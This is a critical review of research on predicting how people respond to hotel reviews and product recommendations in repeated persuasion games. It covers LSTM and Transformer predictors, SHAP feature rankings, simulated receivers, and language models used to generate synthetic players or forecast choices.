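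| Choice-rate Transformer | 25.2 | 16.7 |
| Per-round Transformer | 33.1 | 33.9 |
| Joint Transformer | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| Support vector machine | 29.8 | 26.6 |
| Always predict the training average | 24.6 | 13.2 |
| Always predict the training median | 24.6 | 16.2 |
| Random guessing | 34.7 | 32.4 |
| Always predict "go" | 36.5 | 17.7 |

No model had a lower error than the rule that predicts the same average for everybody. The choice-rate LSTM only tied with it.

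One reason is that most receivers are close to average, and another is chance. Suppose every receiver had a 73% probability of going to each hotel, regardless of the review. Over ten rounds, the choice rate would have a standard deviation of 14 points. Over a single round, the rate can only be 0 or 100%, and the standard deviation would be 44 points. Across all ten suffix lengths combined, someone who always predicted 73% would have an error of about 24 points. The average rule's actual error of 24.6 is hardly larger, so differences between people may have contributed little to it. Chance could also explain a result the researchers left open, that the error on the choice rate rises as the prefix gets longer, even though the model then has more information about the receiver. A longer prefix means a shorter suffix, and an average of fewer choices is harder to predict.

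On the bins, the per-round LSTM had a macro F1 of 48.3, against 13.2 for the average rule. That comparison makes the LSTM look better than it is, because a rule that makes the same forecast for everyone can score in only one bin, so its macro F1 can't exceed 25. Random guessing, which scored 32.4, is a fairer baseline. It matched or beat most of the models, and only the per-round LSTM was clearly better. The LSTM scored 14 points higher than the per-round Transformer, but its lead was significant in only one of the six runs.

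Apel and colleagues conclude that their models are valuable for predicting people who deviate from the average. The per-round LSTM reached an F1 score of 50.9 for choice rates below 25%, where the average rule scored zero. But someone with a low choice rate in the suffix is not necessarily unusual. A person who goes to seven of the ten hotels but refuses the last one has a choice rate of 70% over the game and 0% in a one-round suffix. Hardly any receivers in the training data went less than half the time, so nearly all the choice rates below 25% must come from short suffixes. The LSTM was probably good at predicting particular refusals, which it could do by recognising a discouraging review. A test limited to long suffixes would better show whether it can identify people who are generally hard to persuade.

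The LSTM had its lowest error when trained directly on the choice rate, but the per-round version, trained on single choices, was better at the less common choice rates. The joint version, trained on both, was slightly better at predicting single choices but worse than the per-round version at predicting the choice rate, on both measures.

### Whether the receiver's history helped

When Apel and colleagues removed the features describing what the receiver had done and kept only the hand-crafted text features, the joint LSTM's accuracy rose from 76.9% to 78.8%, the highest in the study.

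| Model | Text only: accuracy / macro F1 | Text and behaviour: accuracy / macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint LSTM | 78.8 / 72.0 | 76.9 / 70.5 |
| Per-round LSTM | 77.6 / 71.2 | 76.5 / 70.0 |
| Joint Transformer | 75.6 / 64.2 | 76.2 / 65.5 |
| Per-round Transformer | 75.5 / 57.7 | 75.3 / 60.1 |

Adding behavioural features made both LSTMs slightly worse at this task but improved the Transformers' macro F1. In predicting the choice rate, the features reduced the choice-rate LSTM's error from 26.6 to 24.7 points but raised the joint LSTM's from 25.9 to 29.7. The researchers report no significance tests for these differences and describe the results as inconclusive. Because they were mainly interested in text, they did not test a model with behavioural features alone, so their results can't show how well these features predict by themselves.

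Apel and colleagues found no strong relation between prefix length and the accuracy of the per-round predictions. If past choices revealed a lot about a receiver, predictions should be better after eight rounds than after two. The comparison is only a rough check, because a longer prefix also changes which rounds the model predicts, and some rounds were harder to predict than others, even for the majority baseline.

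This design gave the model little chance to benefit from history. Receivers' choices were related to their choice in the previous round, which the model rarely knew. Of the 55 predictions per game, only nine concern a round that directly follows the prefix. In the others, the latest choice the model knows about is two or more rounds old. A real travel agent would not have this handicap, because they learn the customer's answer after every offer. The coarse behavioural features may also have hidden some of the effect of history, since a heavy loss could well affect trust more than a trivial one.

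The results show that such a model can learn which reviews tend to make people go to the hotel, but not that it can learn what works on one particular person, which a sender would need to tailor reviews. A single game of ten rounds may contain too little information about an individual.

### How far the ranking of models can be trusted

Apel and colleagues conclude that a sequence model is the best choice for this problem and that the support vector machine's poor results show the need for neural networks. The second claim rests only on the choice rate, because they never tested a support vector machine on single choices. Their support vector machine also used a plain average of the suffix reviews. Six lukewarm reviews can have a similar average to three raves and three complaints, although receivers would respond to them very differently.

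The result also depended on whether the test games used new hotels. In an additional experiment, they used the same hotels and reviews as the training games, and the support vector machine with hand-crafted features predicted the choice rate better than every other model and baseline on both measures. The LSTMs did well with both new and repeated hotels, so they may be the safer choice for new ones. But a travel site mostly promotes hotels whose reviews many customers have already seen, and for those the support vector machine, the simplest of the three methods, might be enough. On single choices, *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* later found a support vector machine about three points less accurate than an LSTM.

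Apel and colleagues attribute the Transformer's weaker performance to a shortage of data, since a model with many parameters needs many examples and each training run had 340 games. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by checking whether the gap widened when the models trained on a half or a quarter of the games. They also did not try a Transformer with fewer than three encoder and three decoder layers, whereas the LSTM could have a single layer. In a later version of the game with more than 70,000 training decisions, the LSTM and the Transformer were almost equally accurate, which fits their explanation.

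The Transformer's scores also seem to come from a slightly different set of examples. With BERT embeddings, the per-round Transformer always predicted "go", as the majority baseline does, yet its error on the choice rate was 37.2 points and the baseline's was 36.5. Leaving out the examples with empty prefixes would explain this, because they have the longest suffixes and therefore the most predictable choice rates. The difference is small, but some of the gaps between the models are also small.

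A more general limitation is that the input already contains every review the sender will show. In the real games, senders picked each review after seeing how the receiver had reacted to the previous ones, so the review in round eight can contain a clue about the choice in round seven. For example, if senders tend to switch to a more modest review after a refusal, a modest review suggests that the receiver has just refused. A forecaster in a live game would not have clues from later reviews.

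It also limits what the forecasts mean. The model estimates what a receiver will do given a list of reviews that some sender actually chose. A sender using it as an adviser would ask about lists that nobody chose, such as the most glowing review in every remaining round. The data may contain few such games, and receivers might become suspicious in ways the model could not have learned. Apel and colleagues describe their task as evaluating a fixed plan and leave to future work the case in which both sides adapt.

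### Which wordings predicted acceptance

People can understand hand-crafted features, so researchers can ask which ones influenced the predictions. Apel and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its input features. SHAP starts from the average prediction, adds the features one at a time and measures how much each one changes the prediction. A feature's effect can depend on which features were added before it, so SHAP averages the effect over all possible orders.

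In an invented example, a model gives an average review a 70% chance of acceptance. The chance is 85% with strong praise, 55% with a complaint about the room, and 75% with both. Praise adds 15 points if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted after the complaint, so its SHAP value is the average, 17.5 points. The complaint subtracts 15 points if it is counted first and 10 if it is counted second, so its value is −12.5 points. The two values add up to the five-point rise from 70% to 75%.

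SHAP is difficult to apply to an LSTM. The researchers therefore trained separate models, based on decision trees, to predict the chance of acceptance from the 42 features of a single review. These models ignored the history and the order of the rounds. The four features with the highest ranking were:

1. The positive part contains words from the strongest group of praise, such as "perfect" or "amazing".
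2. The negative part explicitly states that there is nothing negative about the hotel.
3. The negative part gives details about the room.
4. The negative part contains words from the middle group of criticism, such as "poor" or "too".

To see whether these features also mattered in the full game, Apel and colleagues trained BERT to recognise them in 600 other hotel reviews, then used it to supply the text input for a choice-rate LSTM. For comparison, they trained BERT to recognise the same number of randomly selected features. The LSTM made smaller errors with the top-ranked features, whether they used one, two, three or all four. Random features helped no more than general further training on the same reviews. This shows that the ranking is not just an accident of the tree models.

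The SHAP ranking shows which features are useful for prediction. Apel and colleagues warn that SHAP finds correlations, and that some of these features may only accompany whatever really persuades people. A guest who writes "perfect" usually had a better stay, praises more things and complains about fewer, so receivers may be responding to the overall impression rather than to that word. The 4,080 training choices also concern only 70 reviews, which makes it hard to separate the 42 features from one another. The researchers report that acceptance was 25% higher for reviews with a positive summary sentence, but this compares different reviews by different guests rather than the same review with and without the sentence.

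The features do not always mean what their names suggest either. The middle group of critical words includes "really". In the 10-point review whose writer called the whole trip perfect, the negative part says the guest "really cannot think of anything" to criticise, yet the researchers' coding marks the review as containing middle-group criticism. The SHAP ranking shows that such words help predict acceptance, but a sender who used it as a list of phrases to avoid could easily be misled.

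The order of the positive and negative parts of a review was the only feature tested in something close to a proper experiment. The computer chose the order at random, so it did not depend on guests' opinions of the hotel, but senders also saw it and could have let it affect their choice. This feature is not among the top four. To learn whether the other features change decisions, researchers would have to edit a single phrase in a review, leave everything else alone and randomly assign the two versions to receivers.

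## Predicting responses to an unfamiliar sender

A travel site that wants to change how it picks reviews could first test the new rule on a model of its customers. But the model would have learned from people who saw reviews picked under the old rule, and how informative a review is depends on how the site picked it. For example, if the old rule showed glowing reviews only for good hotels, customers would have come to trust them, and the model would have learned that bookings follow glowing reviews. If the new rule showed the most glowing review of every hotel, customers would have some bad stays and become warier. The model would have no examples of this, so it would probably forecast too many bookings.

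Researchers use the term "off-policy prediction" for forecasting how people respond to senders whose way of choosing messages was absent from the training data. This matters for manipulation because a sender with a model that does this well could test a misleading strategy on the model in private and use it on people only once it works there.

Apel and colleagues recruited human senders in the same way for their training and test games, so they did not face this problem directly. In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (journal version 2025), Shapira, Madmon and colleagues replaced the human senders with simple programs, which let them control which senders a model learned from.

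### The mobile game and its senders

The researchers offered a phone game called *Travel or Trouble* in the app stores from May 2022 to January 2023. It kept the ten rounds and seven reviews of the original but changed the scoring. A player earned one point for going to a hotel with a mean score of at least 8, or for staying home when the mean was lower, no matter how far the mean was from 8.

Each player met six senders in a fixed order. To move to the next sender, the player had to earn 8 to 10 points in a single game, depending on the sender, and could try as often as necessary. About half of the 1,068 hotels were good, so a player who decided by coin toss would earn at least 8 points in only about one game in 18. In the instructions, players were told that every booking earned the sender a reward, and they were invited to work out each sender's strategy.

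People who downloaded the game before December 2022 played against one group of six senders, and people who downloaded it later played against another. The models learned from the earlier players' responses and had to predict those of the later players.

| Group | Players | Choices | Median choices per player | Median games per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training senders | 210 | 71,579 | 273 | 34.5 |
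| Test senders | 35 | 15,625 | 367 | 55 |
| Both | 245 | 87,204 | 280 | 37 |

Every sender followed a fixed rule for showing the hotel's best review, its worst review or the one closest to the mean. The choice depended on at most two of four yes-or-no questions: whether the current hotel was good, whether the player went in the previous round, whether the previous hotel was good, and whether the player had more points than hotel visits. There are 1,179 different rules of this kind, from which Shapira and colleagues chose twelve, trying to make the two groups very different overall.

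They describe three of the twelve in words. The greedy sender always shows the best review. The honest sender shows the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. The backward-looking sender shows the best review if the player accepted the previous offer, and otherwise the review closest to the mean. For two hotels from the original game, these rules would select reviews with the following scores.

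| Sender | Hotel 5 (good, mean 8.11) | Hotel 3 (bad, mean 7.44) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10 | 9.6 |
| Honest | 10 | 5 |
| Backward-looking, after "go" | 10 | 9.6 |
| Backward-looking, after "stay home" | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The honest sender's reviews are unrepresentative and make Hotel 3 look much worse than it is. But they separate good hotels from bad ones, so a player who understands the rule should almost always choose correctly. The greedy sender's reviews of the two hotels are nearly the same, so a player has to look for small differences in enthusiasm. The greedy and honest senders were in the training group, but the backward-looking sender was in the test group, so the models had to predict responses to it without having seen anyone play against it.

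### How much accuracy an unfamiliar sender costs

To measure how much an unfamiliar sender reduces accuracy, Shapira and colleagues trained an LSTM on 34 of the 35 test players and had it predict the remaining player's responses, repeating this for each player. It was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for an LSTM trained on 34 players who had faced the other senders.

The gap of 1.6 percentage points is small, and the unfamiliar senders may not explain all of it. The two training sets had the same number of players, but players in the test group made about 446 choices each on average, compared with 341 in the training group. The model for familiar senders therefore had about 30% more data.

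More data also seems to compensate for training on different senders. An LSTM trained on all 210 players from the training group reached 82.6% accuracy on the test group, compared with 81.8% from training on 34 players who had faced the same senders as the test group. A company with records of many customers may therefore lose little accuracy when it makes a modest change of policy, at least if the new rule uses the same components as the old ones.

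### The simulated receiver

Recruiting people to play against hundreds of senders would be expensive, so the researchers wrote a program that plays the receiver and ran it against senders whose rules were drawn at random from all 1,179. Each simulated receiver meets six senders and replays each one until it earns at least 9 points, up to 100 games per sender. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, a related 2024 paper, uses language models to play the receiver.

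In every round, the program picks one of four ways to decide:

1. The trustful rule looks at the sender's record. The receiver goes if its estimates of the last few reviews agreed with the true quality of those hotels. The estimate is the review's real score plus some random noise, because people can't read an exact score from a text. How many rounds the rule looks back varies between receivers.
2. The language-based rule looks only at the current review. A language model, Google's Text-Bison, guesses the score from the text, and the receiver goes if the guess is 8 or higher.
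3. The random rule ignores everything and chooses at random.
4. The oracle always makes the correct choice. It stands for a receiver who has worked out how to play.

The first three rules start with a weight of one third each, and the oracle starts at zero. A weight is the probability that the program uses that rule in the round. After each round, the program multiplies each of the three simple rules' weights by 1 − γ and gives the oracle whatever is left. It draws γ at random for each rule:

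γ ~ Uniform(−η/10, η)

Here η is the improvement rate. Because γ can be slightly negative, a receiver occasionally gets worse. The average γ is (η − η/10) / 2 = 0.45η.

With an improvement rate of 0.1, the simple rules lose an average of 4.5% of their weight per round. Together they have 95.5% of the total weight after one round and about 63% (0.955¹⁰) after ten. Each simple rule then has about 21%, and the oracle has 37%.

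The researchers finally chose a rate of only 0.01. (Their list of rates tried includes 0.1 but not 0.01, so it probably contains a misprint.) At 0.01, the simple rules still have about 96% of the weight after ten rounds. How much the oracle matters then depends on when the weights reset to their starting values, and the paper's descriptions of this conflict. In the main text, they reset at the start of every ten-round game, so the oracle would make only about one choice in 50. In a figure caption, they reset when the receiver meets a new sender, so the oracle's weight would keep growing from game to game, reaching about 36% after ten games. The caption's version fits better with the researchers' claim that a simulated receiver will eventually beat any sender.

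In each pass through the training data, a model first learned from the simulated receivers and then from the real players. Four simulated receivers per real player worked best, and ten worked less well.

### What the simulation added

Shapira and colleagues tested the LSTM, the Transformer and three other kinds of model: Mamba (a more recent sequence model), XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), and a fully connected network (a plain neural network that does not process the rounds in order). Every model predicted one choice at a time and had access to the earlier rounds of the same game, either in full or through summary features such as the player's last choice and points so far. This is easier than predicting a whole suffix, so the accuracies aren't comparable with those of Apel and colleagues.

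The researchers also measured how accurately the models predicted hard choices. They trained each neural network 15 times with different random starting weights and called a choice hard for that network if the 15 versions did not all make the same prediction. For XGBoost, a choice was hard if the model's confidence was between 40% and 60%. They used the version of each model trained only on human data to identify its hard choices, so each kind of model has its own set. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without and then with simulated data.

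| Model | All choices | Its own hard choices | Share of choices that are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82.6 → 83.6 | 53.7 → 60.8 | 15.0 |
| Transformer | 82.3 → 83.4 | 56.5 → 61.3 | 20.9 |
| Mamba | 82.6 → 83.7 | 56.2 → 61.8 | 20.8 |
| Fully connected network | 80.9 → 82.5 | 54.9 → 61.6 | 17.5 |
| XGBoost | 81.8 → 82.9 | 49.9 → 57.2 | 12.5 |

For comparison, a majority vote, which predicts for each review whatever most training players did after reading it, was right 77.4% of the time.

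The paper's abstract gives the main result as a 7.1% improvement on the most challenging 15% of cases. This is a gain in percentage points, as the LSTM's accuracy on those cases rose from 53.7% to 60.8%. Its accuracy on the other 85% stayed at about 88%, so its accuracy across all choices rose by about one point.

How the researchers picked the hard choices also favours the simulation a little. They selected cases on which the LSTM without simulated data was unstable, and a model tends to do badly on cases where it is unstable. On the choices that were hard for the LSTM trained with simulated data, that model still did better, but by a smaller margin, at 58.1% against 53.8%. A fairer summary is therefore a gain of about four to seven points on difficult choices.

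The gain looks real because it appeared in all five kinds of model and, on hard choices, for each of the six test senders. The confidence intervals are narrow, at about ±0.1 points for all choices, but they mainly measure how much the results vary between the 15 training runs, and don't show how much the results would change with a different group of 35 players.

It is less clear that the simulation helps specifically with unfamiliar senders. In an earlier version of the paper, simulated data improved the LSTM on new players by 1.02 points with new senders and by 1.05 points with the senders from training. If the main benefit came from exposure to more kinds of sender, the gain with new senders should be larger. The simulation may instead have kept the models from fitting the training data too closely.

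Models trained only on simulated receivers did worse, with 78.6% for the LSTM and 78.7% for the Transformer. These scores are slightly better than that of the majority vote, which used tens of thousands of real choices, though Shapira and colleagues call them disappointing. Someone with no customer records could get within about four points of a model trained on people, although the researchers used human data to choose the simulation's settings.

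Adding real players still helps much more than adding simulated ones. Adding one simulated receiver for each real player gave about 30% of the improvement that came from doubling the number of real players. However, simulation takes almost no resources, while each additional person takes time to recruit.

### Which parts of the simulation mattered

To find out why the simulation worked, the researchers removed parts of it and measured how much of the LSTM's gain remained.

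| Simple rules in the simulation | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Trustful, language-based and random | 100% |
| Trustful and language-based | 89.2% |
| Language-based and random | 80.8% |
| Trustful only | 71.5% |
| Language-based only | 70.9% |
| Trustful and random | 50.3% |
| Random only | 10.9% |

A simulation with only the oracle gave 28.8%. The trustful and language-based rules each provide most of the benefit without the other, which suggests that the sender's record and the text contain useful, overlapping information. The smaller differences mean less, because if the full gain is the one point on all choices, the difference between 100% and 71% is only about 0.3 points of accuracy. The effect of the random rule is also inconsistent, since adding it to the language-based rule helped but adding it to the trustful rule hurt.

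When the researchers set the improvement rate to zero, so that simulated receivers never learned, the simulation no longer helped. They conclude that learning over time is important, and they show that real players also made more correct choices as they approached their final game against a sender. The evidence from real players is weaker than it looks, because the final game against a sender is by definition the only one in which the player reached the target, so even people who guessed would show a jump at the end. The games furthest from the end also come only from players who needed many attempts, and these players were probably weaker throughout. Players may well have learned, but a better test would follow the same people from their first game onwards.

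The researchers also compared how often people and the simulated receivers went to the hotel for each review. The correlation was 0.79 for the full simulation and 0.81 for the language-based rule combined with the oracle. When they made the same comparison for each pattern of choices and outcomes in the previous two rounds, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.79. The simulation that behaved most like people therefore did not produce the best training data. Shapira and colleagues suggest that random choices make the trained model more robust even though they don't resemble human behaviour. The simulation's success is therefore not good evidence that people decide by these rules.

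The trustful rule alone had a correlation of 0.69 with people's responses to particular reviews, which is puzzling because the rule, as the researchers describe it, does not use the current review. The program may have worked somewhat differently from the description.

### Features and embeddings

The models received 36 of the yes-or-no features that Apel and colleagues had designed. This time an OpenAI language model called Davinci, rather than people, labeled the topics in each review. The features outperformed embeddings from BERT and GPT-4 most clearly when the LSTM trained on a lot of simulated data.

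The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers compressed each embedding to 36 numbers to match the number of features. They used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the reviews differ most, but those may not be the directions that matter for a booking. Two reviews may differ greatly because one is about a beach and the other about a conference centre, while a short remark about a dirty room hardly changes the embedding. A language model also helped produce the features, so the result is weak evidence that language models are poor readers of reviews.

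### Why the LSTM did slightly better than the Transformer

The LSTM beat the Transformer by 0.3 points across all choices without simulated data, and by 0.2 points with it. Its lead was often larger on hard choices. With simulated data, the LSTM scored 62.8% and the Transformer 61.3% on choices that were hard for the Transformer, and 60.8% and 59.5% on those that were hard for the LSTM. Without simulated data, the two scored about the same on the LSTM's hard choices, at 53.7% and 53.9%.

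Shapira and colleagues suggest that the LSTM has an advantage because it tends to give extra weight to recent events, as people do, and experiments with people rarely provide enough data for a Transformer to learn this weighting.

The fully connected network's results count against this explanation. It has no memory that favours recent rounds, yet with simulated data it reached 61.1% on the LSTM's hard choices, marginally better than the LSTM. Recent events may still be important, because every model received the player's previous choice and the quality of the previous hotel as input features. But the Transformer received them too, so it didn't have to learn from the data that the last round matters. Across all choices, the fully connected network was about one point behind the LSTM, so processing the rounds in order seems to help a little.

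The LSTM's advantage could also come from its longer memory. The researchers let it carry part of its internal state from one game to the next, and they mention no equivalent for the Transformer. A player who has already failed five times against the greedy sender probably reads the sixth set of reviews differently, and only a model with information from the earlier games could account for that. Researchers could test the recency explanation by hiding all but the last two rounds from both models, or by giving the Transformer the fading attention that Hegazy and colleagues used. Shapira and colleagues did neither, but the overall difference is so small that the choice between the two models hardly matters here.

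### Using such a model to rehearse a policy

These accuracies don't fully show how well the model would work for a sender testing a new policy before using it. When the model predicts a player's choice in round eight, it already has that player's real responses to the new sender in rounds one to seven. A travel site that has never used the policy has no such responses, so it would have to feed the model's own predictions back in as if they were real choices, and mistakes could build up. With the backward-looking sender, for example, a wrongly predicted refusal in round three would change which review the customer sees in round four.

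Total bookings would also matter more to the site than single choices. Suppose 60 out of 100 customers would accept an offer, and the model gets 16 of the 100 wrong. If it misses eight bookings and predicts eight that don't happen, it still forecasts the correct total of 60. If all 16 mistakes are bookings that don't happen, it forecasts 76. Shapira and colleagues report accuracy, but not separate scores for "go" and "stay home" or predicted and actual acceptance rates for each sender. Without those rates, their results don't show whether the model could pick the most effective of the six test senders.

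The models received the player's reaction time as an input, but the researchers don't specify whether this was the time taken over the current choice or an earlier one. If it was the current one, a sender wouldn't have this input before sending the message.

The test was also easier than a real change of policy because it used the same hotels as training, so the new senders chose from reviews that had already appeared there. The majority vote scored 77.4% using only how earlier readers had reacted to each review. Shapira and colleagues argue that real travel sites also keep mostly the same hotels for long periods. Their argument is reasonable for a site that changes only how it selects reviews, but not for a sender that writes new messages.

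The test senders also closely resembled the training senders. Both groups contained rules that ignored the game so far, rules that depended on the hotel's quality or the player's past behaviour, and rules that combined the two. No sender had more than three reviews to choose from, and none adapted to the wording that worked on a particular player. The researchers tried only one split into training and test senders, because collecting more human data would have been costly. Even among these simple senders, the LSTM's accuracy in the earlier version of the paper ranged from 78.6% for one test sender to 88.9% for another, a much larger difference than the simulation made.

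Finally, the data include only the 245 players who beat all six senders. At least half were students, many of whom played for course credit. The data leave out people who gave up because a sender kept misleading them, and these may be the people a manipulative sender could exploit most easily. Unlike most people booking a holiday, the remaining players set out to catch the senders' tricks and kept trying until they succeeded.

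## Language models as sources of training data and as predictors

It took about eight months to collect usable data from 245 players of the phone game. A sender who wants forecasts sooner can use a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which word comes next. The model can play the receiver in games that are then used to train a smaller predictor. It can also take the record of a real person's game and predict that person's next choice directly.

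### Language models in the receiver's place

The October 2025 version of *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* applies the first idea to the phone game. The researchers gave a language model almost the same instructions that human players had read, followed by the first review, and asked it to answer "Go" or "Don't Go". After each answer, a program told the model whether the hotel was good and how many points the model had, then supplied the next review. The earlier rounds stayed in the model's input, so its answers could depend on the sender's record. Each synthetic player faced the six senders from the earlier of the two groups, playing at most two games against each.

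The researchers simulated players with five models: Alibaba's Qwen-2-72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Chat-Bison, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. To make the players differ, they began each prompt with one of eight personas. Some prompts told the model to "behave like a pessimistic person", for example, and others to behave like someone who cares about the hotel's price or staff. In a test with Chat-Bison, mixing personas reduced the number of synthetic players needed to reach a given accuracy.

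The researchers then trained predictors on these games and tested them on 100 real players, repeating the test with 50 random selections. For comparison, they trained the same predictors on up to 110 other real players. They used only people's first two games against each sender, because players answered faster in later games and may have stopped paying attention. Training and testing involved the same senders, so the results don't show how well a predictor trained on synthetic players would work with an unfamiliar sender.

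As a baseline, the researchers also created players that respond only to the current review. Qwen assigned a probability to each possible score for the review, the program drew a score from those probabilities, and the player went to the hotel if the score was at least 8.

### How many synthetic players replace a person

The table gives the accuracy on real players, in per cent, by the source and number of synthetic players.

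| Source of the games | 64 players | 512 players | 1,024 players | 4,096 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-72B | 77.1 | 78.2 | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76.1 | 77.2 | 77.3 | – |
| Sentiment of the review only | 76.4 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| Chat-Bison | 73.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 75.8 | 75.4 | 75.7 | – |
| Llama 3, 8B | 72.0 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 71.9 |

Training on 110 real players gave about 78%. Matching that with synthetic players from Qwen took more than 256 but no more than 512, or between two and five for each real player. Training on 4,096 synthetic players beat the human data by about one percentage point. The paper's main result, that synthetic data can outperform human data, therefore rests on a comparison with a small human sample. Nobody tested whether data from a few hundred more people would have closed the gap.

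The choice of language model mattered more than the number of players. Only Qwen and Gemini beat the sentiment baseline, and Gemini needed more than 128 players to do so. Data from the smaller Llama model gave about 72% regardless of the amount. A sender without human data would not know which model to pick, so it would still need data from some real customers to check the models against.

Synthetic players also take computing time. One Qwen player took 7.5 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors, so 512 of them took 64 hours. The hand-written simulated receivers from the earlier phone-game study needed almost no computing, and a predictor trained only on them reached 78.6%. But that test used different people and senders, so we can't tell from the two figures which kind of synthetic player is better.

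Predictors trained only on synthetic data are poorly calibrated, which accuracy does not measure. Suppose a predictor gives a 90% chance of "go" to each of 100 choices, and people go in only 75 of them. The error for that group is 15 points, and the expected calibration error is the average over all such groups, weighted by size. A sender who used this predictor to plan total bookings would expect 90 bookings instead of 75, even if it named the more likely choice every time. Predictors trained on games from any of the five language models had a larger calibration error than the predictor trained on human data. Training on both kinds of data gave a smaller error than training on human data alone.

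The 110 people's games helped most when the researchers used them to fine-tune the language model itself, that is, to continue its training. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on these games raised its accuracy as a direct predictor from 74.7% to 79.6%. The researchers then had the fine-tuned model play the receiver and trained an LSTM on its games. The LSTM reached 80.1%, the best result in the study, although the same Llama model had been the worst source of synthetic data before fine-tuning. Adding the 110 people's games to the LSTM's training data left its accuracy at 80.1% but cut its calibration error from 0.15 to 0.08.

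The researchers warn that others could use such methods maliciously. The fine-tuning result makes this more plausible, since a sender would need only about a hundred customers' records and a small, freely available model.

### Whether history matters beyond sentiment

Players who respond only to the current review can't punish a sender for an earlier deception. A predictor trained on their games therefore can't learn this behaviour, and its accuracy stayed near 76.6% regardless of the number of games. The players simulated by Qwen could react to what had happened earlier, and a predictor trained on their games reached up to 79.1% accuracy.

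The researchers' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that history is the dominant factor in this game. People went to the hotel about 1.4 times as often as they stayed home, so always predicting a visit would be right about 58% of the time. Sentiment alone adds roughly 18 points, and Qwen's full games add another 2.5. Those 2.5 points may not all come from history, because Qwen's players also had personas and judged each review themselves instead of following a fixed threshold.

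A cleaner test changed only how much history the model saw. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller Llama model again but showed it only the last one or two rounds, both in training and in play. An LSTM trained on the resulting games predicted people's choices less well than one trained on games from the model that saw the full history. So events from more than two rounds ago seem to influence people's choices.

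They also compared how often language models and people went to the hotel in each of 21 situations, defined by the previous two choices and their outcomes. Models whose rates were closer to people's produced better training data, but models whose responses to review scores were closer to people's produced worse data. With only five language models, a single unusual one could create either pattern.

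History mattered least with the honest sender, whose reviews separate good hotels from bad ones. The sentiment baseline beat training on either Qwen's data or the human data for this sender. Once a receiver trusts the sender, only the tone of the review matters.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Apel and colleagues, whose LSTM became slightly worse when they added the receiver's past behaviour. But their model rarely had access to the previous choice, whereas the phone-game predictor did. The phone game's senders also followed fixed rules that a player could work out over several games.

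### A persuasion game with free text

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of economic games in which players can write their own messages, whereas senders in the hotel game choose among existing reviews. In the persuasion game, a seller offers a product at a fixed price in each of 20 rounds. The seller sees whether the product is good, but the buyer knows only the probability *p* that it is. If the price is 1, a good product is worth *v* to the buyer and a bad one is worth nothing.

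A buyer who ignores the messages gains *pv* − 1 on average from each purchase. With *p* = 1/3 and *v* = 2, that is a loss of a third of the price, so this buyer should never buy. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, a seller who could commit to a policy would recommend every good product and a fraction *q* of the bad ones:

*q* = *p*(*v* − 1) / (1 − *p*)

Here *q* is one half, so the buyer is just willing to buy. The seller cannot commit, but the buyer learns over the rounds how reliable the recommendations are. In one version, the same buyer plays all 20 rounds and sees the whole history. In another, each round has a new buyer who sees only how often earlier buyers bought and how often they got a bad product.

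3,405 people played GLEE's games against a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their opponent appeared under a name such as Alice, and nobody told them it was a language model.

The study of synthetic hotel players also checked its method on some of these games. It trained predictors on games in which language models played both roles and tested them on 90 games with human buyers. Purchases outnumbered refusals by 11.8 to 1, so always predicting a purchase would be about 92% accurate, and the study used AUC instead of accuracy for this reason. With at least four rounds of history as input, predictors trained on 1,024 synthetic games beat those trained on 72 games with people. This supports the hotel result, although 72 games is very little human data to compare against.

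### Reading a forecast from next-token probabilities

A language model can also make the forecast without playing or writing anything. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* uses this method on 10,050 human decisions. The researchers put the rules and the history of a game into the prompt and end it with the beginning of an answer, in effect "decision:" followed by an opening quotation mark. The model then assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. If "yes" gets 0.57 and "no" gets 0.38, the forecast is

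0.57 / (0.57 + 0.38) = 0.60

The remaining 0.05 belongs to tokens that don't answer the question, and the calculation excludes it. The method needs no sampling and works the same way for every model whose probabilities are accessible.

It also allows a comparison between two stages of the same model. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an aligned model, like those in chatbots, has been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The researchers compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models from 23 families, all with freely available weights. For each pair, they calculated the correlation between each model's forecasts and people's actual choices, coded as 1 or 0, and counted a win for the model with the higher correlation.

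| Game | Human decisions | Pairs compared | Base wins | Aligned wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 1,788 | 79 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation over a price | 1,182 | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 94 | 81 | 13 |
| All | 10,050 | 235 | 213 | 22 |

The first three games come from GLEE. The matrix games are ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which two players choose between two actions in each round.

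### How large the advantage is

Most wins in the persuasion game were narrow. The winning base models' predictions had correlations between 0.30 and 0.38 with people's choices, and they typically led their aligned partners by about 0.08. A correlation of 0.35 means the forecasts account for about 12% of the variation in choices (0.35²), compared with about 7% for a correlation of 0.27. Neither correlation is high enough for a sender to predict individual purchases reliably. Aligned models won four times, three of them by 0.15 or more. In bargaining, base models had a much larger advantage, with a median of 0.36 among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

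Two filters left only 36 of the 120 pairs in the persuasion game analysis. One removes a pair if either model gives the possible answers less than 80% of the probability on average. This is sensible, since the forecast would otherwise rest on a small share of the model's probability. But it excluded, for example, all eleven pairs from Google's Gemma family, whose aligned versions almost never continue with "yes" or "no".

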